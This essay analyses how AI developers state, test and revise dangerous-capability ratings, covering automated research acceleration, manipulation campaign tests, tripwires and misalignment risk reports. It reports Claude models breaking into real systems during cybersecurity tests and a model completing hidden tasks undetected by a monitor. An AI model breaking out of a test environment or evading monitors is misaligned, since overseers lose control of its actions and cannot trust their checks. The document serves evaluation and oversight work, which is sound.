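OpenAI could still learn about its false alarms by retesting GPT-5.3-Codex on Irregular's current challenges, with as much time and computing as Astra had. If the model failed nearly all the challenges that a High model should solve, the three canary tests probably triggered the alarm too early, and OpenAI could account for that when setting pass marks for its next models. If it solved many of them, the February precaution would look much better justified than it did at the time.

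## Stating the rating and revising it as evidence changes

OpenAI reported that it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but it did not report how likely it thought the model was to have reached that level. Evaluators publish several verdicts that sound alike but commit them to different things.

| Verdict | What it claims about the model | What the evaluator should add |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | It probably has the capability | Evidence for each part of the threshold |
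| Treated as reached | Nothing, because it describes the safeguards | What would end the precaution, and a date for checking |
| Cannot rule out | The evidence is too weak to exclude the capability | A rough probability, and the test that would settle it |
| Inconclusive | The testing did not settle the question | The next test, and the safeguards until then |
| Not reached | It probably lacks the capability | The tests it failed, and how often a dangerous model would fail them |

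Stating a probability is more important for "cannot rule out" than for the other ratings. If a developer rules out a capability only when its probability is below 1%, the phrase covers both a 2% and a 90% probability. With a cut-off of 9%, as in the earlier example with B at 500, only the 90% probability would justify safeguards.

Some wording leaves the evaluator's verdict unclear. In September 2026, Anthropic said of Mythos 5.1 that it did "not believe that the model has conclusively surpassed" the threshold for manipulation. Someone 90% sure that the model had passed the threshold could agree with that sentence. In the same document, Anthropic called the danger from automated research "not applicable" to the model, although it also reported early signs that research might be speeding up and said it was less confident in its assessment than before.

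### Automated research after the tests ran out

By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer easily rule out that a model had reached the company's lower threshold for automated research. Its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 didn't depend on that judgement, because Anthropic had promised a report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That condition is much easier to check than whether a model can do a researcher's job.

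Anthropic had already practised rating sabotage risk on its models from summer 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk to be very low but not fully negligible. Outside evaluators at METR thought the later Opus 4.6 report generally presented its evidence clearly (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

METR (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's separate claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. It thought the staff survey behind the claim provided little evidence, partly because the survey had a small sample and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it.

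Anthropic's current policy covers that possibility, since a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly driven by automation, also meets the threshold. In April, Anthropic clarified that the doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. The two can differ a lot. If half of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments, and AI makes the other half four times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic's staff estimated a roughly fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, but the company estimated that overall progress sped up less than twofold. METR suspects the staff estimates were too high.

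Anthropic rated Mythos 5.1 mainly on its staff's experience that the model was not close to replacing them, especially senior researchers. It also used CoBench, an internal test that gives a model the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. This is a good use of a proxy because Anthropic stated the score it would expect from a model that had reached the threshold.

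METR also tested Mythos 5.1 and reviewed its scores on 212 benchmarks. The model did very well at speeding up the training of a small language model, where progress is easy to measure, but was below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. METR also stated that it was not checking whether the model had crossed any particular Anthropic threshold, so its findings support the verdict on replacing staff more than the verdict on pace.

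### Has the pace doubled?

Anthropic measures pace partly with an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos 5.1 scored 162, with a margin of error from 158 to 169. At the average rate of progress since June 2024, scores would take about nine months to rise from the bottom of that range to the top. Errors in different models' scores are probably related, so comparisons between models may be more precise than this suggests, but one new model isn't enough to tell whether the pace has changed.

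The index jumped with Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic thinks this was a one-time gain and that progress then continued at its old rate. But a lasting acceleration could begin with the same jump, so it takes several more models to tell the two apart.

Anthropic acknowledges that its indicators lag behind recent changes. If the pace of progress doubles on 1 January, a company's average over the past 12 months will be only 1.5 times the old pace at the end of June. The average won't double until the end of December, when the company has already made two years' progress in one. A developer that waits for a sustained doubling should therefore expect to recognise it late.

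The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI had sped up research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Saying that Anthropic "cannot rule out" a doubling would have described the private report better than the public wording did.

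In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed before models become dangerous.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gave only the central estimate, "around twice as quickly", and omitted the range, which is wide enough to support either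 verdict.

The verdict can also depend on how Anthropic attributes the increase. Suppose the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the extra speed. AI is then the main reason for the doubling, which meets the policy's criterion. But AI alone has made progress only 1.6 times as fast, so Anthropic could still report that it sees no "AI-attributable 2× acceleration", the phrase it used in September. Anthropic should say which calculation it uses before it sees the next estimate.

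Outsiders can't do the calculation themselves. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

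The measurement problem extends to released models. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### An inconclusive result on manipulation

Anthropic sets its thresholds for manipulation in the document that explains how it complies with the law, not in its Responsible Scaling Policy. To reach Tier 2, the upper threshold, a model must be able to run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

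To test for this, Anthropic had models run campaigns lasting several simulated weeks on imitation social media platforms, which sometimes banned their accounts. The models tried to reduce turnout for a candidate in one scenario and to inflame divisions within a country in the other. The table shows median scores out of 32 from eight attempts at the hardest level by versions of the models with reduced safety training.

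| Model | Reducing turnout | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive. The first of its two reasons was that the model scored at or near the top of the scale, so the test could no longer clearly distinguish ability levels near the threshold. This is a weak reason to doubt a passing score. A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilograms can still show that someone weighs more than 140, even if it can't show how far above 150 they are. If Anthropic now thinks the Tier 2 range starts too low, that is a different problem, and the company should say where the range ought to start.

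The second reason is much better. Claude models played the campaign's targets, and fooling a simulated person doesn't show that the same message would work on a real one. But Anthropic knew this before it ran the test. If simulated targets make a high score inconclusive, the test could clear a model but could not show that it had reached Tier 2.

A test like that can still be useful if the developer decides beforehand what to do if a model passes. Anthropic wrote that it was strengthening its protections and developing a more realistic test. It could also have reported separately that the model could run a campaign in simulation and that nobody had tested its effect on people, so that readers would know which part of the threshold was still in doubt.

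### Why known weapons get a different default

Anthropic presumes that its strongest models can help make known biological weapons unless it has compelling evidence that they can't. For manipulation and automated research, it wants evidence that a model has crossed the threshold. Yet in all three areas, it can't confidently show whether its models are above or below the threshold.

Different safeguards can still be reasonable. A successful biological attack could kill millions of people, and nobody could reverse it. An influence campaign can do lasting damage to an election, but platforms can remove accounts and opponents can respond. A filter against persuasion would also interfere with campaigning, advertising and ordinary argument, so false alarms would do more damage. If such a filter avoided a loss of 100 units when the model was dangerous and caused a loss of 50 when it wasn't, it would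 be worth using only if the chance of danger exceeded one third.

That argument applies to a broad filter. Watching for one customer who runs hundreds of fake accounts would interfere with far less legitimate work, so it would be worth doing at a much lower probability. Similar reasoning applies to automated research. Stopping development on a false alarm could be very expensive, but writing a sabotage report isn't, and Anthropic wrote one in February without deciding that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold.

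Anthropic's use of different safeguards in the three areas is easier to defend than its use of different burdens of proof. It could apply "cannot rule out" in all three and then explain why that leads to strict filters in one and lighter measures in the others. Critics could then challenge its view of the potential losses without having to guess what it believes the model can do.

### Choosing finer triggers in advance

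Developers have less room to reinterpret a result if they have already published what they will do in response. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes breaking each dangerous capability into smaller "but for" skills, without which the dangerous action would be impossible. Evaluators would arrange these skills in zones, from basic abilities to those closest to an unacceptable risk, and companies could attach specific safeguards to each zone.

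Apollo also wants developers to tell government AI safety institutes about a precursor as soon as they identify it, before they release the model. The institutes would then alert one another. A developer could still argue that the result meant little, but the institutes would already know the result and the zone.

The proposal depends on each skill being necessary. In Apollo's own tests, precursor scores predicted scheming poorly, which showed how hard such skills are to choose. If a skill isn't necessary, a model can become dangerous without triggering the safeguards, and the developer can truthfully claim to have followed its policy. If the skill is necessary but common, nearly every model, including harmless ones, will trigger them. Apollo suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lead the first attempt at consensus. That could be quicker than waiting for a standards body,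 but the companies would be helping to choose their own triggers.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes fewer and higher triggers. A tripwire is a capability dangerous enough that a developer commits in advance to delaying any model that has it until strong protections are in place. Karnofsky looks for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. Tripwires are for protections that are hard to build, because developers can add quick and cheap ones once the risk seems somewhat plausible.

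Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that someone could in principle run within about a year. Developers can use easier tests first to rule the capability out, and give harder ones only to models that pass. If a model passes the limit eval, no harder test is practical, and Karnofsky thinks developers should arguably assume a strong possibility that it has the capability. Naming the hardest test in advance stops developers from responding to every pass by asking for a harder test.

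The limit eval for persuasion would use real people. Experts would try to use AI to change votes more cheaply than the best existing methods, and researchers would randomly assign volunteers to the AI or to traditional persuasion. This would answer Anthropic's objection about simulated targets, although a short trial would provide little evidence about manipulation that takes months.

A badly chosen tripwire could be expensive. Suppose a developer promises strict controls if AI halves the cost of changing a vote. In a trial, the cost falls from $100 to $40, but most people change their minds back within a week. The developer would have to restrict the model over an effect that barely lasts. A different model might build trust slowly and do more harm, yet look no better than advertising in the trial. Karnofsky calls the proposal a sketch and expects people to revise the tripwires. (He also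 discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

Developers need a way to correct a bad trigger that doesn't also let them dismiss every inconvenient result. They could honour the trigger for the model that set it off and change it only for later models. If an unnecessary restriction loses 3 units of value a week and the next model arrives in ten weeks, keeping the promise would lose 30 units. That loss may be worth accepting to make the next promise credible, but the loss from a trigger that halted all development would be too large. Triggers with larger consequences should therefore require stronger evidence.

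### Checking a low-risk verdict

Anthropic also rates the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe by acting against its wishes. In August 2026, it raised that rating from "very low" to "low" after learning that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

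Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain, though it thought its arguments probably still supported a rating lower than "low". That is a sensible response to a surprise, but without numbers attached to the two ratings, readers can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends the new rating with eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. In METR's October review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good enough.

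METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

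A low risk rating that depends on limited capabilities needs checking whenever models improve. By September, Mythos 5.1 was better than any earlier Claude model on some tests of covert ability. In one test, it completed hidden tasks undetected 22% of the time with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and 14% with it on. The earlier Mythos Preview had managed 15% in both settings, against a weaker monitor. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" because it judged that Mythos 5.1 was not much more able to undermine current oversight than Mythos Preview was when first deployed.

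### When to lower a rating

Developers have loosened safeguards more visibly than they have lowered ratings. In July 2026, Anthropic allowed all users of Claude Opus 5 to search source code for security flaws, a use that Fable 5 still blocked. Opus 5 was substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, and the change helped defenders. Anthropic continued to block searches of compiled programs, a technique attackers use more often. It did not have to claim that Opus 5 was harmless, because it was deciding which uses to allow.

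A rating should come down when evidence about the model changes. If a rival releases an equally capable model, the first model's capability rating should stay the same because its capabilities haven't changed. The developer might still loosen its safeguards, since restricting the model may now prevent less harm. A developer that rewrites a threshold should report the model's rating under both the old and new wording, so that nobody mistakes the rewrite for an improvement in safety.

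Experience after release can justify a lower rating if people would probably have noticed the capability had the model possessed it. METR accepted Anthropic's February verdict on Opus 4.6 partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in an important field. Many people would have had reason to try this, and to announce it if they succeeded. A year without a biological attack would be much weaker evidence, because attempts are rare and nobody capable of carrying out an attack might have used the model.

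When the evidence comes from a search for incidents, developers need to know how many the search would miss. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. This is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic could measure the search better by planting a hundred realistic fake incidents and counting how many the search finds.

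Testers should base a lower rating for a dangerous capability on a test that models known to have the capability nearly always pass. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has reached a threshold, and that 95% of models above the threshold and 30% of those below it pass the test. Failing the test then lowers the chance to about 1.8%. If only 60% of models above the threshold pass, failing lowers it only to 12.5%, which might still justify safeguards. Testers should use the version that the developer will release, with its safety training reduced if refusals could hide what it can do. They should give it at least the tools and computing budget that a serious attacker would have.

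As in biosafety, someone outside the organisation that wants the lower rating should judge the evidence, and the lower rating should lapse if the conditions it depends on change. Developers can loosen safeguards in stages, starting with vetted users.
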